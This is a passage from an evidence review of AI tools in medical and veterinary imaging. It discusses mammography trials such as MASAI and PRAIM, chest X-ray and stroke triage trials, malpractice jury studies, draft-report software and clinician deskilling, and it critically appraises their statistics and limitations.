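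A clinic can also have the clinician and the AI read each image separately, and bring in another person only when they disagree. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* tested this arrangement with 22 readers. When AI replaced the second radiologist and humans settled disagreements, neither sensitivity nor specificity was meaningfully worse than with two radiologists. The arrangement suits screening programmes that already pay two readers. A veterinary practice would need a remote specialist to settle disagreements.

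### Blame for missing what the AI flagged

A radiologist who overrules a correct AI alert may also face a legal penalty. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 1,334 American adults acting as jurors in two invented cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other, a patient died after a radiologist missed an abnormality in the chest (Medicine@Brown, 2025). The team varied whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had found the problem.

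According to AZmed, the maker of the fracture tool Rayvolve, 72.9% of jurors found against a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. When the AI had missed it too, half did. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that this fell to a third when jurors also learned how often the AI was wrong when it read a scan as normal. A practice that keeps a vendor's error rates on file may therefore have useful evidence to show a court.

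A 2026 follow-up tested whether reading a scan before seeing the AI output helps protect radiologists from liability. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that nearly 300 mock jurors considered a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. The patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions of the case. About 75% of jurors found against the radiologist who had read the scan once, after seeing the AI output, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it alone first and then again with the output. In an interview with AJMC (2026), Bernstein accepted that reading twice takes longer and said each practice must weigh the time against the liability.

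The mock jurors read short summaries and did not hear from opposing experts and lawyers, as real jurors would, so the percentages are not forecasts of verdicts. But fear of blame already affects some radiologists. Two of the nine in the aneurysm experiment told Kim, Schramm and colleagues that they would feel compelled to follow up an AI alarm for legal reasons even if they doubted it was real. In a clinic where others feel the same, some false alarms will lead to scans that no radiologist thought the patient needed.

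## Randomised trials in patients

Reader experiments end with the clinician's answer. In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients at random to care with or without AI, then compare what happens to the two groups.

Random assignment matters because a hospital that installs AI often changes other things at the same time. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a Scottish service where the average time to lung cancer treatment fell from 58 days to 51 after it introduced AI for chest X-rays. The service had also added a radiologist, administrative support and someone to guide patients through their appointments, so nobody could tell whether the AI had contributed. A randomised trial avoids this problem because both groups share the same staff, scanners and waiting lists.

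A trial also compares whole ways of working, so its result includes the effect on patients when radiologists trust the software too much or ignore it when it is right. This makes the result a good guide for a clinic that plans to work in the same way, but a poorer one for a clinic that would use the software differently.

### 106,000 women in Sweden

The best-known trial is MASAI, which ran at four Swedish breast-screening sites between April 2021 and December 2022. In early 2026, AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* described it as the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) explains how the trial worked.

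After each woman's mammogram, a computer randomly assigned her images to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination. In the AI group, the Transpara software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The vendor had calibrated the software to put about a tenth of examinations at each score, but only 7.2% scored 10 in the trial.

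The software also marked suspicious areas on mammograms with scores of 8 or more. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but the team asked them to switch on the marks only after they had read the images. The radiologists knew which group each woman was in, but the women did not. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's images to read.

The figures for interval cancers, sensitivity and specificity come from the trial's final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

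| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

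Screening with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. The rise in detection is too large to put down to chance, but its size is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 9% to 51%. An earlier analysis of the first 80,000 women had put the rise at about 20%. Hernström and colleagues suggest the radiologists may have learned to use the software better as the trial went on.

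In MASAI, the AI group had 76 more cancers detected but only seven more false alarms. That is a far better ratio than in the Rome test of chest X-ray software, where the program alone raised about eight extra false alarms for each extra patient it found. In MASAI, radiologists decided which women to recall. The team had asked them to recall every woman whose score was in roughly the top 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women.

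The trial also tested for false reassurance, which had been marked in the British experiment by Taib and colleagues. Most cases carried a low score, and the designers wanted the scores to make radiologists slower to recall women at low risk and more suspicious of images from women at high risk. If low scores had led radiologists to dismiss many visible cancers, some of those cancers should have appeared later as interval cancers.

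### Why 12% fewer interval cancers is weak evidence

The main outcome of the MASAI trial was interval cancers, and the team designed it as a *non-inferiority* trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. This is a sensible aim when the new method has another advantage, in this case far fewer readings. The team set the margin at 20%, so AI would pass if the trial could rule out a rise in interval cancers of 20% or more.

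The interval cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the control group, which is the widely quoted 12% reduction. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Because 18% is below the 20% margin, AI narrowly passed the non-inferiority test.

The same confidence interval includes 1, the value that represents no difference. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other. If AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about four trials out of ten (p = 0.41).

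Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) reported that AI had "achieved a 12% reduction", and the radiologist it interviewed called the improvement clinically relevant. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, more accurately described the reduction as nonsignificant. The trial's best single estimate is still 12%, but a trial would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a true reduction of that size.

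*What MASAI reinforces about AI in USA screening mammography*, published by Transpara's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, also advertises 27% fewer aggressive interval cancers. This figure compares 43 cancers with 59. A rough calculation gives a confidence interval from about 51% fewer to 8% more, so chance could explain this difference too. Gommers and colleagues present the difference only as a description of the data.

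The non-inferiority result may be enough to justify using AI in a screening programme short of radiologists. Even at the pessimistic end of the confidence interval, AI would add about one interval cancer for every 3,200 women screened, while nearly halving the number of readings.

### Earlier diagnosis or overdiagnosis

Finding more cancers is not always a benefit. *Overdiagnosis* means finding a cancer that would never have harmed the patient, who is then treated unnecessarily. Slow-growing tumours are the most likely to be overdiagnosed.

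The AI group had about 11 fewer interval cancers, or about 32 fewer at the optimistic end of the confidence interval. If all of the 76 extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, the difference should have been about 76. Most of them would therefore probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening round. Some of those women gained an earlier diagnosis, which may mean milder treatment or a better chance of survival, but others may have gained nothing.

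Overdiagnosis, the detection of tumours that would never have caused harm, could explain some of the rise in sensitivity in the AI group. The trial calculated sensitivity as the share of known cancers that screening found, and a cancer became known only if screening found it or it surfaced later as an interval cancer. A harmless tumour found with AI's help therefore raised sensitivity, while a similar tumour that went unnoticed in the control group did not count as a miss.

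The types of cancer found are somewhat encouraging. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. Radiologists in the AI group found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 6 in the control group. The other 23 extra cancers were *in situ*, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. Of those in the milk ducts, none was low-grade, the kind that most worries critics of screening, and 12 were high-grade.

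Hernström and colleagues stress these findings, but another of their results is less encouraging. The AI group had 33 more invasive cancers of grade I, the least aggressive grade, and only six more of grade III. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. The European panel was therefore too confident when it thought the extra cancers suggested a real clinical benefit and not overdiagnosis.

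Later screening rounds could help show whether AI mostly brought diagnoses forward or led to overdiagnosis. If it mostly brought them forward, women in the AI group should have fewer cancers found at their next screen than the control group. Overdiagnosis becomes the more likely explanation if their total number of diagnosed cancers stays higher for many years.

### One country, one product and two readers

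MASAI tested one version of one program, on images from one make of mammography machine, in one region of Sweden. Of the 16 radiologists, 11 read more than 5,000 screening examinations a year. The radiologists recalled only about 2% of women, a low rate by international standards. Radiologists who recall women more readily might accept more of the software's false alarms, and less experienced ones might be easier to mislead. Earlier prospective studies in Sweden and Hungary, which used different software or workflows, found only 4% to 5% more cancers with AI.

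The comparison with two radiologists further limits the trial's relevance. In most American clinics, one radiologist reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to eliminate. Radiologists in the AI group made about 1.15 readings per woman, so an American clinic that copied the Swedish method would do about 15% more readings.

A clinic where one radiologist reads each scan might still find more cancers by adding AI. In MASAI, one radiologist and the software replaced two radiologists for nearly 93% of the women in the AI group, and the group as a whole did at least as well as the group without AI. But MASAI had no group with a single unaided reader, so it did not measure how many more cancers such a clinic might find or the effect on false alarms.

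ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* reports that further randomised trials are under way in Norway, Australia and the United Kingdom. Several programmes in Sweden and Denmark already use AI, mainly because they lack staff.

*AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes another trial, ScreenTrustMRI, which uses AI to select candidates for an extra scan. The software scores mammograms that radiologists have already read as normal. Women with scores in the top 6.9% can join the trial, which randomly assigns them to have an MRI scan or not. The main outcome is advanced breast cancer over the following 27 months. Because the software selects the women in both groups, the trial will show whether MRI helps women with high scores, but not whether AI selects women for MRI better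 than another method would.

### Chest X-rays reported sooner, cancers diagnosed no sooner

Woznitza and colleagues tested AI as a triage tool in the LungIMPACT trial at five National Health Service (NHS) trusts in England. The patients were adults whose family doctors had sent them for a chest X-ray. A program called qXR analysed every X-ray. On randomly chosen days, it also alerted the radiology department to images it classified as abnormal, so that staff could report them first. The trial's analysis covered 93,326 X-rays.

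| Median time from X-ray | With prioritisation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| To the report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| To a CT scan, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| To the start of cancer treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

As intended, reports arrived about 13 hours sooner with the triage tool. But patients did not get CT scans, diagnoses or treatment significantly sooner, and their cancers were no less advanced at diagnosis. Woznitza and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not use AI to decide which X-rays are read first in this setting.

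This null result is fairly strong. The team planned for enough lung cancer cases to detect a ten-day reduction in the time to diagnosis, and 558 patients had the disease. The confidence interval runs from 17% faster to 16% slower, or about a week either way. A reduction of a few days remains possible, but a large one is very unlikely.

This is probably because patients spent most of their wait in other queues. English guidance calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious chest X-ray, but in April 2025 the median wait for a chest CT was 15 days. Getting the X-ray report half a day sooner makes little difference if the patient then waits two weeks for a scan.

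An earlier randomised trial shows that faster reporting can help if the rest of the service changes too. In *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (2022), radiographers, the staff who take X-rays, reported the images at once and could send patients straight for a CT scan. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32 without any AI, though the trial included only 49 cancers, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In LungIMPACT, only 172 patients had a CT scan on the same day as their X-ray, split almost equally between the two groups.

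Radiologists in both groups of LungIMPACT could see the software's marks, so the trial did not test whether AI helps them find lung cancer. A later analysis of the data suggests that it sometimes could. In 53 of the 558 patients with cancer, the radiology report was normal but the software had flagged something. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days for patients whose report and software reading were both abnormal.

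Not all 53 can be counted as cancers that the software caught and a person missed. The software could have flagged an enlarged heart or an old scar elsewhere in the image, and Woznitza and colleagues know of only a few cases in which the person who wrote the report definitely made an error. Following up every such flag would also take a lot of work, because the software and the report disagreed on 30% of all X-rays. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these disagreements and found nothing to act on in 81%.

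### Stroke treatment eleven minutes sooner

Saving minutes matters more in a stroke caused by a clot in a large artery of the brain. Doctors can remove the clot through a tube, in an operation called a thrombectomy, which works better the sooner they start.

*Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of Viz.ai software at four hospitals in the Houston area. The software checks CT scans for a blocked artery and sends an alert to the stroke team's phones within minutes. All four hospitals began without the alerts and switched them on at different times, a design known as a stepped wedge. The researchers randomised the order, except that they chose the main teaching hospital to go last.

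Among 243 patients who had a thrombectomy, the operation began about 11 minutes sooner after arrival once the alerts were on. Adjusting for gradual improvement over the months of the trial barely changed the result. The proportion of patients who could live independently afterwards did not differ significantly, but a trial of this size could easily miss a modest benefit.

Deaths fell from 31% of patients to 13%. A drop that large is hard to attribute to saving 11 minutes, and the comparison did not adjust for differences between the patients treated earlier and later in the trial. The fall in deaths deserves much less weight than the time saved.

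The trial also cannot separate the effect of the AI read from that of the phone application that delivered it. The application let the whole team view the scan and exchange messages, which alone may have saved several minutes. Because the trial included only patients who had a thrombectomy, it could not measure how often the software missed a blocked artery or sent a false alert.

The same difficulty arises in a larger Chinese trial, GOLDEN BRIDGE II. *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality* (Zhang, Ding and Jing, 2026) reports on 21,603 stroke patients at 77 hospitals, 38 of which used a computer system to guide care. Patients at those 38 hospitals had a lower risk of a new vascular event, such as another stroke, within three months. Most imaging trials never measure this kind of benefit to patients. But, as AuntMinnie's *CDSS improves outcomes among stroke patients*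 explains, the system not only analysed brain images with AI but also classified the stroke's cause and recommended treatment. A physician who rated the trial for McMaster PLUS, a service that appraises medical research, noted that the system aimed to prevent further strokes and would probably help most where doctors follow guidelines poorly. Better prescribing, rather than AI image reading, could account for much of the benefit.

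Evidence on AI triage of brain bleeds is weaker because the main recent study did not randomise patients. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a Prospective CT Study Reveals About Adjunctive AI for Triage* reports that the software did not make radiologists more accurate or faster across 9,954 head CT scans.

### Fracture trials still in progress

SAMURAI-Fracture, a trial of RBfracture in English emergency departments, began recruiting in January 2026 and had no results when its protocol appeared in August. *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence* describes it as the first randomised trial to measure the clinical and economic impact of AI fracture detection in emergency care. Three groups of hospitals and minor injury units will each alternate monthly between using and not using the software for six months.

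The main outcome is the share of patients who have an unnecessary contact with the health service because of a wrong diagnosis. For example, a patient might return in pain with a missed fracture, or attend a fracture clinic with an unbroken wrist. This is a good outcome to use because it counts only errors that affect the patient's care. It should also show whether a fall in missed fractures comes with a rise in false alarms.

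The trial has some weaknesses. Doctors may learn from the software and read better even in months without it, which would reduce the measured difference between months with and without the software. The radiologists whose reports serve as the reference standard can see the software's marks, which may bias some of their answers towards the software's. The vendor, Radiobotics, is paying for the trial, according to ISRCTN's *Medical utility of artificial intelligence for fracture detection in the emergency department* (2026), an entry in a public register of trials. A statistician who does not know in which months the software was on will analyse the data, which offers some protection against bias.

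A second trial, led by a hospital group in Salzburg, aims to enrol 4,800 emergency patients at three sites. DecenTrialz's *Evaluating AI Assistance for Faster and More Accurate Detection of Bone Injuries* listed it as recruiting in January 2026. The trial covers fractures, dislocations and fluid in the joints. Commercial tools did poorly on the last two in the Munich test.

### What a veterinary trial would need

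Ndiaye, Kim, Ellingsberg and the Murdoch team used stored X-rays, and none randomly assigned animals or clinics to care with or without AI.

The human trials are a poor substitute for veterinary ones. In MASAI, experienced radiologists rejected most of the software's strongest warnings, and most veterinary practices have no radiologist to do this. The LungIMPACT result may not apply to animals either, because a veterinarian can often scan or operate on the same day. A read that arrives in minutes could therefore change an animal's treatment, even though it made no such difference for patients waiting weeks for a CT scan.

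Veterinary clinics could copy the fracture trial's design by using the software only in alternate months. For vomiting dogs, researchers could count how many dogs with an obstruction the clinic sent home at the first visit and how many dogs had unnecessary surgery.

If practitioners sent home 40% of obstructed dogs and AI cut this to 30%, a trial would need about 350 obstructed dogs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. It would have to enrol about 3,500 vomiting dogs if one in five were obstructed, or nearly 12,000 at the Munich rate of 6 in 100. Both totals would be somewhat higher in practice because dogs at the same clinic tend to receive similar care.

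These numbers are large for a university, but a vendor could reach them. SignalPET's software was already in more than 2,300 clinics when Ndiaye and colleagues wrote, so five or six vomiting dogs from each would be enough. Follow-up would be harder because the clinics would have to find out what happened to every dog they sent home, including those whose owners went elsewhere.

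## What happened when clinics used the tools every day

Few imaging products have been tested in a randomised trial. For the rest, the best evidence of benefit comes from hospitals that used the software on their own patients and recorded what happened. American breast clinics did this on a very large scale with an older kind of software, and the results were disappointing.

### Computer-aided detection in American mammography

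Computer-aided detection (CAD) marked areas of a mammogram that might contain cancer, and the radiologist decided whether to act on each mark. The FDA approved it in 1998, but by 2001 American radiologists used it on fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. In 2002 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, increased its payment for CAD. By 2008 radiologists used it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

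In early laboratory tests, CAD marked most of the cancers on selected images. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, checked whether it helped in ordinary practice. They compared 495,818 mammograms read with CAD to 129,807 read without it. The mammograms were read between 2003 and 2009 by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities. The researchers used cancer registries to identify which women were diagnosed with cancer within a year.

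| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| *In situ* cancers found per 1,000 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

Only the difference in *in situ* cancers was statistically significant, and those are the cancers most likely to be overdiagnosed. At the time, Medicare paid about $7 per examination for CAD, and many private insurers paid more than $20. Lehman and colleagues put the total cost at over $400 million a year.

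CAD may even have done harm. Among the 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. At those rates, they would miss about six more cancers in every 100 women with cancer when they used CAD. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup and radiologists may have used CAD on harder images. They cite an earlier experiment that offers a plausible explanation: radiologists were less likely to report certain visible lesions if CAD had left them unmarked. Similarly, the British readers in Taib's experiment missed cancers that modern software had labelled normal.

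Current software is more accurate than computer-aided detection (CAD) and can be set to mark far fewer images, so it may well do better. But CAD's history is still a reason to distrust two common arguments for buying a product: that it scored well on stored images and that insurers pay for it.

### How records from daily use can mislead

A before-and-after comparison sets a clinic's results with the software against its earlier results. Anything else that changed in the meantime can affect the result, as it did in the Scottish lung cancer service that hired staff when it introduced AI. The mix of patients can change too. Suppose a clinic reads 1,000 X-rays a month at three minutes each, then installs AI and also takes on 500 simple follow-up X-rays a month that need one minute each. Its average reading time falls by 22%, even if the software saves no time.

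In a side-by-side study, researchers compare examinations read with and without AI over the same period, so changes in staff or equipment affect both groups. The results can still mislead if radiologists choose when to use the software, because it will appear to make them slow and error-prone if they open it mainly for difficult images, and fast if they open it mainly for easy ones.

A hospital can also run the software on every examination without showing the radiologists its output. Nobody chooses the cases, and the hospital can count the findings the software would have added, but it can't learn whether the radiologists would have believed them.

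Vendors often help produce the evidence. People from the companies that made the software co-wrote the German and Hungarian breast-screening studies below, and Aidoc and Vetology released figures on their own products. A company that finds no benefit has little reason to publish, so published results are likely to be better than typical ones.

### Nearly half a million mammograms in Germany

The largest study of modern AI in daily screening is PRAIM, which Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) describe in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. It covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each could use either Vara's AI software or an ordinary image viewer. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one radiologist used the AI.

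The software tagged about 57% of examinations as normal, and the radiologists could see this tag in their worklist before opening the images. It also had a "safety net" for the 1.5% it rated most suspicious. An alert appeared only after a radiologist had read one of these mammograms as normal. The radiologist could then change the answer or reject the alert.

During the study, the researchers learned that some radiologists were using the AI viewer to read the examinations the AI had tagged as normal, then switching to their usual software for the rest. The usual software had better tools for comparing images and made it easier to share marks with colleagues. The switching left more of the women with cancer in the group without AI, so the researchers had to change their planned analysis to adjust for which radiologists had read each examination and whether the AI had tagged it as normal.

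| | AI, unadjusted | No AI, unadjusted | AI, adjusted | No AI, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

In the adjusted figures, which Eisemann and colleagues treat as the main result, radiologists found 17.6% more cancers with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and did not recall more women. In the unadjusted figures, they found only about 8% more cancers with AI and recalled 16% more women. An adjustment was clearly necessary, and several other statistical methods gave similar answers. But the increase in cancers found is safer to rely on than the recall result, because it appears both before and after the adjustment, while the recall result depends entirely on it.

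The safety net provides more direct evidence. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts, changed their answer after 1,077 of them, and eventually diagnosed 204 cancers in those women, or about 0.8 per 1,000 screened. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed. That is probably too strong, because each alert went to only one of the two radiologists, and the other might have spotted some of the cancers.

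The AI's "normal" tags may also have falsely reassured radiologists. In the group without AI, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the software had tagged as normal, but they couldn't see the tags. At that rate, they would have found about 36 cancers among the 154,891 examinations tagged as normal in the AI group, but they found 20. Chance or the radiologists' choice of cases could explain the difference. Even if the tags caused it, the loss would be small compared with the safety net's gain.

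Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower. Vara obtained certification for this way of working in 2026, but radiologists in the study did read those images, so the figures are calculated from their records.

PRAIM's adjusted figures show one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women, about 0.6 *in situ* and 0.4 invasive. The confidence interval for invasive cancers runs from 4% fewer to 21% more. In the MASAI trial, by contrast, most of the extra cancers were invasive. PRAIM's 2025 results do not include interval cancers, so they do not show how many of the extra diagnoses helped the women who received them.

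A Hungarian screening service avoided the problem of radiologists choosing their cases. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes how the service kept both radiologists and added Kheiron's software as an extra reader. If the software flagged a woman whom the radiologists had cleared, another review followed. Any cancer found in that review was one the usual process had missed. The service found 0.7 to 1.6 extra cancers per 1,000 women, a range that includes PRAIM's estimate, but this method can only increase the number of readings.

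### Aneurysms that only the software flagged

Northwell Health, a hospital system in New York, silently ran Aidoc's aneurysm-detection software on 3,856 CT scans of the brain's arteries. Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) reports that the software found 55 aneurysms that the radiologists had not reported, equal to 39% of the radiologists' own total.

| | Radiologists | Software |
|---|---|---|
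| Aneurysms found, out of 195 | 140 (71.8%) | 165 (84.6%) |
| Found by neither of the others | 30 | 55 |
| False alarms | 11 | 46 |
| Positive reads that were right | 92.7% | 78.2% |

The radiologists and the software made different mistakes, which is what a clinic wants from a second reader. Following up the software's 101 extra flags would have found 55 aneurysms, and the other 46 were false alarms. That ratio is good compared with most chest X-ray software. The overall agreement between the radiologists and the software, on more than 96% of scans, means little because about 95% of scans showed no aneurysm.

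The total of 195 includes only aneurysms that the radiologists or the software found. It leaves out any that both missed, so both sensitivities are probably too high.

The 39% is also the most that the software could have added, because reaching it would have required radiologists to accept every correct flag. None of the radiologists saw the software's output, so the study did not test the claim that radiologists who use AI will outperform those who do not, which its lead author, Shlomit Stein, suggests in O'Sullivan (2026), *AI complements radiologists to help improve brain aneurysm detection*. *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, a reader experiment in which radiologists did see AI output, found that the software neither improved their performance nor shortened their reading time.

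The benefit also varied with the patient. According to O'Sullivan, the software found 18 extra aneurysms among hospital inpatients, with seven false alarms. Among outpatients it found four, with more false alarms than aneurysms. An outpatient imaging centre that bought the product because of the 39% figure would probably be disappointed. Most of the extra aneurysms were small, and many aneurysms never cause symptoms. Finding one might lead to a timely operation, or to years of follow-up scans for something harmless.

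Running a tool silently can also expose a badly chosen cut-off before it affects anyone. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography software did well on 115,973 stored examinations from five British screening services. The team then ran the software silently on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, and had to reset the cut-offs because these cases differed from the earlier ones.

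### Draft reports and the time they save

Software that drafts reports has the best evidence of saving time. Northwestern Medicine, a group of 12 hospitals based in Chicago, built a program that drafts a report on any X-ray within seconds. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported with a draft and 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported just before they started using the program.

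Average reporting time fell 15.5%, from 189 seconds to 160. The margin of error is wide, from about 8 to 51 seconds saved. Colleagues who did not use the drafts showed no change in speed over the same period, so a general change at the hospitals is unlikely to explain the saving.

Radiologists could choose when to use a draft, and may have chosen X-rays where they expected it to help. The analysis also left out anyone who had used the drafts fewer than ten times, some of whom may have given up because the drafts slowed them down. Huang and colleagues put the total saving at just over 63 hours, or 19 seconds per X-ray. The saving per X-ray may be low because a large share were chest X-rays, which take less time to report.

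The drafts needed a lot of editing. The radiologist's changes amounted to 31% of the draft's word count in a typical chest report and 63% in a typical report on other parts of the body. Editing was apparently still quicker than dictating from scratch.

Other radiologists reviewed 800 of the reports without knowing which had started as drafts, and found no difference in accuracy. Radiologists later added corrections or other notes to 17 of the reports written with drafts and 16 of the earlier reports written without them. These checks would have caught a large drop in quality but not a small one. A review of 400 reports of each kind could easily miss a slight increase in a serious error.

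Aidoc has released a larger comparison for First Read, its drafting software, which is still investigational. The comparison measured report quality instead of time. According to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026), specialists reviewed more than 20,000 reports without knowing which radiologists had used the software. They found disagreements likely to matter clinically in 2.4% of CT reports written with First Read and 4.4% of those written without it. For chest X-rays, the rates were 3.3% and 4.8%.

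If those differences are real, First Read prevents about 20 important disagreements per 1,000 CT scans and 15 per 1,000 chest X-rays. Northwestern's review was too small to detect a change of that size. But Aidoc calls its study preliminary, and hiding the software's role from reviewers does not correct for any differences between the radiologists or patients in the two groups. A reviewer's disagreement also does not prove the report was wrong.

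In veterinary medicine, Vetology reports that its software saved its teleradiologists 24% of their reporting time. In *Veterinary Teleradiology Reporting Times*, Wallack, Fox and colleagues (2025) timed two of these radiologists, Wallack and Fox, on X-rays of a single body region between January 2023 and April 2025. The company paid for the work through salaries. The radiologists described what they saw, and the software turned those findings into conclusions and recommendations in their own style. Most of the saving probably came from faster writing, so it is weak evidence of how well software reads X-rays.

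The 24% also seems to describe the increase in output rather than the time saved. Output rose from 6.5 to 8.0 reports an hour, which is 23% more reports but only 19% less time for each. At those rates, a day of 40 cases would take about 70 minutes less, well short of the "up to 3 hours" that the company mentions.

Wallack and colleagues excluded every report that took longer than 20 minutes, which removed 19% of the reports written without AI and 8% of those written with it. This was reasonable if interruptions caused the long times, but it hid some of the software's benefit if difficult cases did. The researchers did not measure whether the faster reports were as accurate. The time saved goes to the teleradiology company, so a veterinary clinic gains only if its reports arrive sooner or cost less.

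### Why flags take time

Detection and triage tools have a much weaker record of saving time than draft reports. Neither the brain-bleed software nor Transpara made radiologists faster in the studies described earlier. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, explains in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that such software can slow radiologists down because they have to check whether every detection is real. Draft reports, by contrast, replace some of the work that radiologists would have done anyway.

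Andrew Moriarity heads a radiology practice in Michigan and describes himself as an optimist about AI. He told Issue Number One, a student news site at the City University of New York, "I have to make more decisions every single day because of the AI."

Based on the chest X-ray test in Rome, Lunit's software raises about 29 false alarms per 100 patients if 20 of them have an abnormality. At 15 seconds each, checking the false alarms takes just over seven minutes. To break even, the radiologist has to save more than eight seconds on each of the 52 X-rays that the software leaves unflagged. The obvious way to save that time is to look at them less carefully, but one of those 52 patients has an abnormality that the software missed, so saving time this way can lead to false reassurance.

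The burden of false alerts depends heavily on the cut-off for raising them. Lehman and colleagues calculated that, on the most optimistic estimate of CAD's benefit, radiologists would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for each extra cancer found. At two seconds a mark, that would take one to two hours. In PRAIM, radiologists saw about nine safety-net alerts per 1,000 women and diagnosed one cancer for every 11 alerts. Examinations that triggered the safety net took a median of 99 seconds to read, compared with 30 for those with neither an alert nor a "normal" tag. Even if the alerts caused all of that difference, they would add only about ten minutes per 1,000 women.

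PRAIM's radiologists read the examinations that the AI tagged as normal in a median of 16 seconds. This does not prove that the tag saved time, because normal mammograms are usually quicker to read anyway and the researchers could not measure reading times in the group without AI.

Northwestern also tried using AI sparingly for triage. Its software searched its own draft reports for unexpected collapsed lungs that needed urgent attention. In a silent run on 97,651 X-rays, in which nobody received the alerts, it raised 78, about one a day, and 56 were real collapsed lungs. It caught 24 of the 33 cases that met the team's definition of urgent. The alerts were ready a median of 24 seconds after the X-ray, while radiologists notified the treating team after a median of 24.5 minutes. In one case, an emergency department sent home a patient with a large collapsed lung and called the patient back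 six hours later, which an alert might have prevented.

### Loss of skill after routine use

Staff who use AI every day may do worse when the software is unavailable. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor steers a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The software analyses the live video and draws a box around anything suspicious. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021.

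One study looked only at colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced the software, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months afterwards. The 19 doctors were all experienced, so inexperience does not explain the drop.

This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes could explain the result. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first, and tired or hurried doctors might have missed more adenomas even if they had never used the software. The patients may also have differed between the two periods.

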